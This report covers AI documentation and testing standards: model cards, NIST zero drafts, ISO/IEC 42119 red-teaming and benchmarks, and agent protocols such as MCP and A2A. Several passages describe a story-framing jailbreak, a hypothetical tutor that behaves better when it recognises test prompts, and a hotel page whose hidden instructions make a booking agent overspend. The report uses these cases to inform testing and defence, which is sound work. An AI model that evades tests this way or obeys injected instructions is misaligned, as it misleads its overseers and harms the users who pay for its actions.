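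Part of the problem is that TS 6254 allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient grounds for it, whether or not the system used those grounds. Either may satisfy a customer, but only a rationale is much use to a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users, because a deceptive model could supply a good justification for almost anything it did.

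## Model cards and datasheets: from papers to NIST's zero draft

Test results help others only if the developer reports them in a form they can find and compare. In 2018 two groups of researchers, both including Timnit Gebru, proposed standard documents for this purpose, one for datasets and one for models. NIST is now preparing a text on the same subject for SC 42.

### The proposals of 2018

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that describes its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test AI. Under the proposal, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is good for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The paper was first posted on 23 March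 2018 and later revised.

Some of the questions are awkward for a company to answer, such as who funded the dataset, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw their consent, how much the workers who collected it earned, and which tasks nobody should use it for. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed automating the process, because they wanted dataset creators to think about their choices while there was still time to change them.

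The researchers tried the questions on two well-known datasets and then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers deleted it and put ethical questions under the relevant stages of the work. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

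*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, October 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The quantitative section should break results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex. A smile detector that makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs has an overall error rate of 5%, but if 40 of those mistakes are on the 100 photographs of older men, its error rate for them is 40%. Mitchell and colleagues found that a real smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

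A standard format makes model cards easier to compare, but "Model Cards for Model Reporting" doubts that anyone could soon standardise them enough to prevent misleading results, because a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. The paper therefore recommends combining cards with other checks, such as outside audits.

### How completely developers document models now

Most of the recent evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), whether a model card mentions safety depends more on who developed the model than on how popular it is. The safety sections often just warn that a model might generate harmful content, without explaining how the developer tested for this.

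Developers are better at describing how a model works than how it might fail. Of 100 model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% covered the model's architecture, metrics and computing needs, but fewer than 20% mentioned interpretability.

Information about data is scarcer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on the site have their training datasets listed in metadata, the labels that software can read. Some developers may name the data elsewhere in the card. Dataset cards have similar gaps. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

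*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 models field by field. It found a licence for 73%, training datasets for 39% and a safety risk assessment for about 10%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe of so many cards and probably reflects the limits of automated checking. The other low figures may also be too low.

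The largest companies disclose less than their resources would allow. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 index changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall reflects more than changes in company behaviour. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

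Companies usually published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

### The zero drafts project

Participants in AI standards work repeatedly told NIST that they need standards quickly and that the standards need expertise from many people who do not usually help write them. It is difficult to meet both needs at once, because a larger committee has more objections to settle. NIST's solution is to gather opinions before the formal process begins and then give a standards body a nearly complete text.

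NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper or outline, writes a full draft, and revises the draft after further comments. It then submits the result as a proposal for a new standard. Anyone can comment by email without joining a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists NIST's AI consortium and listening sessions run by outside organisations as sources of advice.

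NIST offered four topics:

- documentation of AI systems and data;
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV);
- concepts and terms for the structure of AI systems;
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks.

It chose documentation and TEVV after considering the comments, and adjusted both to reduce overlap with existing standards projects.

| Date | Step |
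|---|---|
| September 2024 | NIST raises the idea of zero drafts |
| March 2025 | NIST launches the project |
| 29 July 2025 | TEVV outline, with comments until 12 September |
| 12 September 2025 | Documentation outline, with comments until 17 October |
| July 2026 | First full documentation draft |
| 16 September 2026 | Comments on the documentation draft close |

The dates of the two outlines come from Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert. As of early December 2026, NIST does not seem to have published a final version of either document, and no standards body has announced that it has taken one up.

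The zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) is further behind. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), and a year later, at the end of July 2026, it still listed only the outline. The evaluation framework it published that August, NIST AI 200-2, appears to be a separate document.

In the outline, "evaluation" is the general term for judging whether something meets criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Testing, one method of evaluation, follows a strict, repeatable procedure. For the school chemistry tutor, verification might confirm that it refuses every type of request on an agreed list. Validation would check whether it is suitable for unsupervised teenagers, who may make requests that are not on the list.

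NIST plans to leave specific test methods out of the main text because it thinks the field is moving too fast to standardise them. An appendix would list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses. A company could therefore use the standard to plan an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, but would have to find the test elsewhere. NIST also warns that many results will be probabilities, and that TEVV may never fully settle some disputed questions about ethical behaviour.

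### The documentation draft of July 2026

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the project's first full draft for NIST. It covers public documents about datasets and models, even when the datasets or models themselves are not public. It contains advice on producing documentation, templates to fill in, and rules for adapting the templates.

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that an organisation write documentation throughout development instead of at the end, share the work among several people, keep the text current and ask readers what they need. The organisation should publish versions that both people and software can read, leave out private or proprietary information, and be careful with details that could help an attacker. They acknowledge that the same evaluation results may help both a customer and a criminal, and leave each organisation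 to decide how much to reveal.

The template for models has eight main fields. A "default profile" adds more detailed subfields and raises the status of most main fields.

| Field for models | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
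| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The dataset template has seven fields. It replaces the design and training field with one for composition and provenance, which covers what the data contains and where it came from. This field is recommended in the basic template and required in the default profile.

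A developer could satisfy the basic model template with a document that only identifies the model. The default profile also requires a short description, a version number for the document and usually a licence, but it does not require any test results.

The templates are stricter about where information goes. If a document includes information that matches a field, the developer must put it, or a reference to it, in that field. Readers and software can then find it in a predictable place, and an empty evaluation field shows that the developer has disclosed no evaluation. Even a mostly optional template could make omissions easier to count than they are on Hugging Face today.

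Other organisations can also write profiles with more requirements. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but cannot relax the basic template. For example, a group of governments could write a profile for frontier AI that requires results from tests for biological and cyber misuse. Certification schemes could likewise require fields that the standard only recommends.

The default profile is weak on risk. It recommends a risk analysis for a model if people have publicly documented harm and traced it to that model or a similar one. It requires one for a dataset under the same condition, and Amironesei and Dunietz do not explain the difference. If a developer privately discovers a new danger that has not yet harmed anyone, the profile might not recommend publishing a risk analysis.

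The draft also excludes whole AI systems. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the tutor's filter for questions about toxic gases is outside its scope. The documentation could describe the model perfectly but omit the safeguard that matters most to a school. NIST left systems out because it considers documentation practices for systems less mature, and it found no principled way to include some system components without including them all.

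### What survived from 2018

The draft's bibliography is still blank, so readers cannot trace its fields to particular papers, but the fields overlap heavily with the 2018 proposals. The table compares those proposals with the default profiles.

| Subject | 2018 papers | July 2026 draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to avoid | Both papers ask for them | Optional field for datasets and models | Kept, but optional |
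| Results by group | Model cards give results for groups and combinations of groups | Optional field that mentions "disaggregated" results but names no groups | Weakened |
| Consent | Datasheets cover notice, consent and ways to withdraw it | Recommended where collecting the data would require informed consent; withdrawal not mentioned | Narrowed |
| Data workers | Datasheets ask who collected the data and how much they earned | Recommended field on annotators' role and how their agreement was assessed | Pay dropped |
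| Funding | Datasheets ask who paid for the dataset | Optional field for datasets and models | Kept, and extended to models |
| Ethics | Model cards have a section on sensitive data, effects on human life, harms and mitigations | Risk and impact analysis, under certain conditions | Separate section dropped |
| Incidents | No dedicated question | Recommended if the dataset or model was already in use | Added |

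The draft also adds fields for synthetic training data, outside evaluation, plans for retiring a model, and the earlier models a developer built on. The additions reflect changes in the technology since 2018. Developers now often start from someone else's model and may inherit faults they never see.

The loss of detail about groups is harder to explain by technical change. Mitchell and colleagues wrote mainly about models that classify people or their language, while NIST wants one template that also works for a model that predicts the weather. That justifies making the field conditional, as the draft does elsewhere, but not making it optional for a model that screens job applicants. The White House had also told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, but it is unknown whether that affected this draft.

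### Eight years to a first draft

The full draft came out eight years and four months after *Datasheets for Datasets* and seven years and nine months after *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. NIST's project took up only the last 16 months, so faster drafting would not have removed most of the delay. Companies had started much earlier than NIST. Microsoft, Google and IBM were all piloting datasheets by January 2020, according to Gebru and colleagues.

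NIST still has to revise the text, and calls the next revision only "possibly final". It will then submit the document to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project and SC 42 accepts, experts can start formal drafting, and international ballots will follow.

If SC 42 accepted the project in January 2027, it would publish the standard in July 2028 on ISO's 18-month track. If the work took 38 months, as ISO/IEC 42001 did after its project plan, the standard would come out in March 2030.

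Congress could create a parallel template. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) published an amendment to H.R. 6461 that would direct NIST to run a pilot programme for documenting models and their data. The programme would produce NIST guidance, not a consensus standard.

### Faster consensus, and whose

Zero drafts plausibly save time, since drafting and commenting made up most of the work on ISO/IEC 42001. A committee that begins with complete templates can argue about particular fields instead of deciding what a template should look like. Amironesei and Dunietz also followed ISO's drafting conventions, including its distinction between "shall" and "should", so the committee does not have to rewrite the text to fit them.

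However, no zero draft has yet gone through a committee, so nobody can measure how much time the approach saves. The 16 months that NIST spent also count towards the total, even though ISO had not yet started timing the project. NIST may have settled disagreements among the people who wrote to it, but not those between countries. ISO members with their own documentation rules, such as those in the EU, may want different fields and could reopen questions that NIST thought it had settled.

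The project makes it easy for a broad range of people to comment, but commenters have no vote. NIST promises to consider their comments and publishes them, but it decides the text itself. Its comment periods do not have to meet Circular A-119's conditions on balance and appeals because they come before the consensus process.

The treatment of whole systems illustrates the doubt. NIST's original topic could have included them, but its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) proposed limiting the scope to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft still left systems out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents businesses, had praised the outline's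 "balanced trade-offs" and asked for a practical, scalable framework. The draft's many optional fields fit that request well.

This does not show that NIST favoured business, since it gave a technical reason for excluding systems and asked reviewers how it could widen the scope without covering everything. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a comment was rejected because it was impractical or because its author lacked influence. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that AI developers explain what comments they received, what they did about them and why. NIST could do the same when it publishes the final zero draft.

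NIST warns that its texts will probably change during formal standardisation. In the TEVV outline, it promised to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national body. In the July draft, it expects to "contribute heavily" but to be one of many contributors. An advocacy group that persuades NIST to add a field could therefore see SC 42 delete it later, and would need a place on a national committee or in a liaison organisation to defend it.

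## Testing language models: benchmarks and red-teaming in ISO/IEC 42119

A template for documenting models can give developers a place to report test results, but readers also need to know what the tests were. NIST plans to leave specific test methods out of the main text of its zero draft on testing. SC 42 is working on such methods in ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. One part covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and another covers systems that generate text.

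### Two ways to test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so a buyer can compare systems by their scores. In a safety benchmark, many of the tasks are prompts that a system should refuse or handle carefully. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium with more than 125 members, launched one called AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Ghosh, Frase and colleagues present it in *AILuminate* (2025) as an industry-standard way to assess the risks of AI products.

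The chemistry tutor's test was a small benchmark. The tutor gave four dangerous answers to 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 0.4%. As with the smile detector, the failure rate for a single category, such as toxic gases, can be much higher than the overall rate, so testers should also report the rate for each category.

Red-teamers change their approach as they go. Suppose the tutor refuses to explain how to make a gas, so a tester asks for a story in which a chemist explains it, and the tutor complies. The tester tries the same trick with 50 substances and it works for 30, a success rate of 60%. The benchmark missed this weakness because none of its prompts asked for a story. However, the school can't use the 60% to estimate how often students will get dangerous answers, since most will never try the trick. A different team might not have found the trick, which makes red-teaming scores hard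 to compare between products.

Once testers know about an attack, they can add it to a benchmark. In October 2025 MLCommons released a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It measures a "resilience gap", roughly how much worse a system does under attack.

### The parts of the series

SC 42 created the series in October 2024 by renaming two existing projects as Parts 2 and 3, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The work belongs to JWG 2, a joint group of SC 42 and JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee.

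| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to standards on testing AI | Planned |
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Technical specification, published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, registered February 2026 |
| 4 | Ontology (a formal map of concepts) for software testing | Planned |
| 5 | Machine-learning systems that do not keep learning in use | Planned |
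| 6 | Knowledge-engineering systems, such as those built from experts' rules | Planned |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Project registered April 2025, at the same stage in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality and safety of systems that turn text prompts into text | Approved project, with a working group's draft by June 2026 |

The planned parts come from the September 2025 business plan. ISO/IEC JTC 1 still used the number 8 for a different topic in that plan, so the numbering may change again.

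Part 2, a 34-page document (ISO/IEC, 2025), explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. Users first identify a system's risks and then choose tests that address them. The tutor company would list answers about poisonous gases as a risk and look for a test of harmful answers. Part 2 would help it choose a type of test and plan the work, but the company would still have to find or write the prompts.

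Part 3 has taken much longer. ISO/IEC (2022) already listed it as an early project, under another number, in July 2022. Voting on a final draft ended in September 2025, but the draft went back to the committee the following month. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft in February 2026, and the British national body still lists Part 3 as a draft. Much of the 2025 text covers mathematical proofs, like those in ISO/IEC 24029-2, and simulations of machines such as self-driving cars.

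Part 7 will give guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting red-teaming for every type of AI system, according to ISO/IEC (2025). Part 8 is the most relevant to chatbots. The 2025 proposal for it, which ISO/IEC circulated through the British national body, describes current methods as fragmented and inconsistent. It treats benchmarks and red-teaming as complementary, and limits red-teaming to attacks that use prompts, which excludes attacks such as tampering with a model's training data.

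### What the series does with a benchmark

MLCommons entered this work in October 2024, when SC 42 approved it as a Category A liaison at the meeting that created the series. Category A liaisons can contribute across the whole committee, while Category C liaisons take part only in a working group. SC 42 also named five representatives to MLCommons, one of them provisionally.

In November 2025 MLCommons announced that its benchmarks were "now in ISO standards". It said that Parts 2 and 3 cite them as examples of standardised testing methods and that both parts had reached the publication stage. Part 3, however, had just gone back to the committee.

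In ISO documents, an example is much weaker than a requirement. A standard's requirements include another document only if the standard cites it as a normative reference. The final draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has two normative references, both to parts of the software-testing series. The July 2025 draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) also has two, one to SC 42's AI vocabulary and one to guidance on evaluating quality. Part 3 covers benchmarking in an annex of about two pages, which ISO/IEC labels "informative", meaning it contains no requirements.

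A company can therefore follow either part without running an MLCommons benchmark, and a good AILuminate result does not show that it has followed either one. MLCommons may be only one of several examples, since Part 3's list of abbreviations includes HELM, an academic framework for evaluating language models. The announcement does not specify which benchmarks the two parts cite. MLCommons also runs MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware and software, so the citations may have little to do with safety.

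Part 8, which MLCommons is helping to write, could have more influence on how companies use benchmarks. But under the proposal, the specification will describe what a good assessment should cover without setting figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

If a system gives no dangerous answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With 5,000 prompts and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 0.06%. A company could report no failures in either case, so Part 8 should at least require companies to disclose how many prompts they used.

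### NIST's faster documents

NIST needs no international vote to publish its own guidance. Its AI 800 series covers some of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42119.

NIST AI 800-1 is about the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, but does not seem to have released a final version. Under the draft, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for those risks, protect the model from theft and measure the risks before release. After release, they should watch for misuse and respond to it. They should also be open about how they manage the risks.

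NIST AI 800-2 is closer to Part 8 because it deals with automated benchmarks for language models. The draft, published in January 2026, describes three stages of evaluation: choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. The tutor failed on four of 1,000 prompts. If those prompts are independent samples of what students might ask, the true failure rate probably lies between 0.1% and 1%. But if the testers wrote 100 questions and reworded each one ten times, the prompts are not independent and the uncertainty is probably greater. A reader who sees only "0.4%" cannot tell which kind of prompts the testers used.

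NIST AI 800-4, from March 2026, covers monitoring after deployment. It draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and difficulties, so it is more useful as a guide to future research than as a set of instructions.

In July 2026, NIST also announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers have never seen the data, their models cannot have memorised the answers. The platform could provide a ready-to-use set of questions, which the published parts of ISO/IEC 42119 do not.

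These efforts could affect federal purchases before Part 8 is finished. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Circular A-119 would not prevent this while no suitable consensus standard exists.

### Why tests wear out

A benchmark can become less useful even if nobody changes it. One cause is saturation, when most models score so well that the test no longer separates them. Suppose two models score 99.1% and 99.4% on 1,000 questions. Their scores differ by three questions, which could easily be due to chance or to mistakes in the answer key.

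Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. If every new model passes a written quiz about growing pathogens, a developer can no longer use the quiz as evidence that its model is harmless. The models may still differ greatly in how much they would help somebody in a laboratory, but measuring this takes a harder and more expensive test.

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmarks. A model that can solve 60% of a certain type of problem but has memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions on a test would score 72%, because it would get those 300 right and 60% of the other 700. Outsiders can rarely correct for this, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data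 and its tests.

Contamination can affect safety tests too. A developer might train the tutor to refuse every prompt in a published benchmark, and its score would improve even if the story trick still worked.

The third problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which it can do from clues such as unusually neat wording or implausible situations. Suppose the tutor recognises 80% of the test prompts and refuses them all, but gives dangerous answers to 2% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.4%. If real students' questions contain no such clues, the failure rate in schools will be 2%, five times the measured rate.

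### Keeping the method and changing the questions

MLCommons proposes that bodies such as ISO agree on broad objectives and qualitative requirements, and that benchmark organisations turn these into precise measures that "evolve rapidly". The plan for Part 8 fits this proposal because it leaves out the numbers.

Some rules for testing should last for years, such as requiring testers to define the hazard, choose prompts that cover it, explain how they graded the answers and report failures by category. These rules don't depend on which model is newest, so even a slow committee could publish them before they went out of date.

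Fresh questions are a good remedy for contamination if their writers keep them secret. They can also delay saturation if they are harder than the old ones. But they make results hard to compare over time. Suppose the tutor fails on 0.4% of this year's prompts and its successor fails on 1% of next year's. The successor may be less safe, or the new prompts may be harder. The testers could find out by giving the new prompts to the old tutor. If it fails on 2% of them, the successor has improved on it. They would need access to the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

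New questions help less with models that recognise tests, because the new ones may contain the same clues. MLCommons compares AI benchmarks to crash tests, which it credits with raising the share of cars with five-star safety ratings in one large market from almost nothing to over 86%. A car behaves the same in a crash whether or not it is a test, so emissions tests are a closer comparison. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. AI systems similarly need monitoring in ordinary use, even if their benchmarks are updated frequently.

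The proposal also affects who controls the test. Under ISO's rules, a dated reference means one particular edition of a document, while an undated reference means the latest edition. If SC 42 required a benchmark through an undated reference, companies would have to use each new version as it appeared, and the benchmark's owner could make the standard stricter or weaker without a vote by the national bodies. A dated reference would keep control with the national bodies, but companies would have to keep using the same test as it aged. SC 42 avoids this problem when it cites benchmarks only as examples, but each company can then choose the test that suits it best.

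As a compromise, the standard could set conditions that any benchmark must meet, such as secret questions, regular replacement and published error rates. Companies could still choose between benchmarks, but could not use one that was five years old and freely available online. Part 8 could include such conditions, since it is meant to cover both how testers assess a system and how they interpret the results.

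In July 2026, SC 42 also published TR 42106, a technical report on whether it is feasible to grade benchmarks by a system's complexity and context of use (ISO/IEC, 2026). Under such grading, an AI tutor for schools could face a stricter test on questions about toxic gases than an AI tool for hospital poisons units.

Even the method may need frequent revision. Part 8 covers systems that take in and produce text. If the tutor could also order chemicals, counting its dangerous answers would miss the harm its orders could do. Rules for reporting results are therefore likely to last longer than rules that assume a particular kind of system.

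### Government institutes and SC 42

Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models, so their experience would be useful to JWG 2, but their formal links to SC 42 were weak in 2025. The committee's September business plan described outreach to the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, but not to any government AI institute. No such institute is among the 26 Category A liaisons listed by ISO either. The closest match on that list is the European Commission, whose AI Office works with CAISI in the international network of these institutes.

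Liaison lists do not show every connection. An institute's staff can join their country's delegation, and CAISI is part of NIST, which already sends experts to SC 42. The institutes' published work has also reached the committee. The proposal for Part 8 cites joint tests that the network ran in November 2024 and February 2025, and a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute. It also mentions two open-source testing tools, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot from Singapore.

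The citations are better evidence of influence than a general promise to cooperate, but they appear only in a proposal, and the drafters may not adopt the methods. In 2026 the network published its agreed practices for automated testing, and Singapore promoted Part 8 when it hosted SC 42's plenary that April. But in June ISO/IEC still listed Part 8 at the first stage after approval, so it is too early to know how much of the institutes' work the final text will include.

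The institutes could help by publishing their methods in a form that a committee can reuse. CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, helps people decide whether to use that model, but JWG 2 needs rules for choosing prompts, grading answers and reporting uncertainty that work for many models. NIST AI 800-2 already covers much of this, and NIST's experts could propose parts of it for Part 8 while that text is at an early stage.

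## AI agents: company protocols and the 2026 federal standards initiative

Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 will cover systems that answer in text, but many AI products now also take actions. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent as a system that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Most agents combine a language model with software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a company's calendar. The model chooses a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

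Agents and tools from different companies need shared rules for describing tools and exchanging messages. Without them, developers might have to build 200 separate connections to link 10 agents to 20 tools. A shared protocol reduces the work to 30 interfaces, one for each agent and each tool.

AI agents also need shared rules for identity and permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. A bank or employer then can't tell whether the person or the agent made a payment, and the agent can do anything the person can.

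AI companies wrote the two protocols described here, and standards bodies have not yet approved either.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, as open-source software in November 2024. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, which lists each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The model picks a tool from the list, and the agent's software sends the server a request in a fixed format. For permissions, MCP relies on OAuth, an older internet standard that lets a user give software limited access to an account through a digital token instead of a password.

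The protocol's largest revision came out on 28 July 2026, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). Servers no longer have to remember each session, a requirement that had made large deployments difficult. Agents must also check which login server sent an authorisation response. This blocks "mix-up attacks", in which an attacker tricks an agent into sending its login code to the wrong server.

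In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The other founding contributors were Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). According to MCP's announcement of the move, the Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget and membership, but MCP's maintainers still decide its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

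Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but a working group or the project's Core Maintainers must sponsor it. A proposal with no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, though its author can revive it by finding one, according to the Model Context Protocol guidelines. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers.

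Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) and a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. The six other Core Maintainers include employees of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

### Agent2Agent

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. While MCP connects an agent to tools, A2A lets agents find one another, exchange information and work together, according to the Linux Foundation.

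An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its web address and the kinds of credentials it accepts. Another agent can then send it a task, which moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Neither agent has to reveal its model, tools or instructions. This makes it easier for rival companies to cooperate, but neither company can see how the other's agent makes decisions.

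A technical steering committee governs the Agent2Agent (A2A) project. Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each hold one of its eight seats, according to the project's governance page. More than 150 organisations supported A2A after its first year, according to the Linux Foundation.

### Booking a trip

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two hotel nights for no more than £600. The agent works through these steps:

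1. It reads the employee's calendar through MCP, using a token that lets it view appointments but not change them.
2. It reads the agent card of a travel company's agent, presents a credential and sends the request through A2A.
3. The travel company's agent searches for flights and hotels, then asks whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable.
4. The office agent answers, either by itself or after asking the employee.
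5. The travel company's agent makes the booking through the airline's and hotel's systems and returns a confirmation.

The protocols specify how the agents communicate at each step, but leave most of the safety decisions to the companies that deploy them.

| Safety question | What the protocols settle | What the deployer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who is making the request? | How an agent presents a credential | Which agents get credentials, and which person each one acts for |
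| What may the agent do? | How it obtains and shows a token | How narrow the permission is, and whether it includes the £600 limit |
| Is the tool trustworthy? | How a server describes its tools | Whether to believe the description |
| Could the data contain an attack? | The format of the data | How to detect hidden instructions and limit the damage |
| When must a person approve? | How an agent pauses to ask for input | Which steps need approval |
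| Who pays for a mistake? | Nothing | What to log, and who is liable under the contract |

A booking can go wrong even if every message follows the protocols. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to choose the most expensive suite. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in data a model reads. The travel company's agent books the suite, and the trip costs £900. If the office agent's token grants permission to book travel but sets no spending limit, neither protocol prevents the £300 overspend.

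Deployers could prevent this with other standards. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions. The employer could use it to include the £600 limit in the permission. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to pass details of the original permission from one agent to the next and narrow the authority at each step.

The employer could also require the employee to approve every step, but people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. NIST calls this consent fatigue. A single request that shows the final price and cancellation terms might protect the employee better than ten requests about minor choices.

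If the employee disputes the bill, the two companies need to work out what happened. Kotz, describing comments that two security and identity coalitions sent to NIST, writes that records should clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Here the employer would need both the original instruction and the confirmation, because the confirmation alone would suggest that somebody wanted a suite.

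### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims:

- to help industry develop agent standards and support American leadership in international standards bodies;
- to encourage open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain;
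- to advance research on agent security and identity.

The second aim commits a federal agency to supporting protocols like MCP and A2A, whether or not a standards body approves them. FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) presents the initiative as part of an American effort to stay ahead of China.

In January, NIST's CAISI issued a request for information on securing agents, with comments due by 9 March. It also planned virtual listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, with submissions due by 20 March, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May, CAISI described related work on agents in healthcare, financial services and education, GovCIO Media reported.

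The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, advised NIST to direct companies to emerging standards for agent security and avoid detailed mandates. It argued that teams cut corners when security requirements are too burdensome (OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*). The foundation has an interest in this advice, but many people share their passwords with agents, which suggests it is right that people skip inconvenient security measures.

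The third consultation, open from 5 February to 2 April, was on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a laboratory that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The laboratory proposed to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, with MCP and OAuth among the candidate standards.

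Many of the paper's questions are still open in research and engineering. Should an agent keep one identity or get a new one for each task? How can a company give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can predict what it will do? How can an agent prove that it is authorized to take a particular action?

The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, the harder part of the travel example. The employer can register its own agent and control what it does, but the travel company has to decide whether to trust an agent it has never dealt with. The problem is worse when the customer is a private individual. NIST wrote in its August post that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a person, and that work on credentials linking agents to people is at an early stage.

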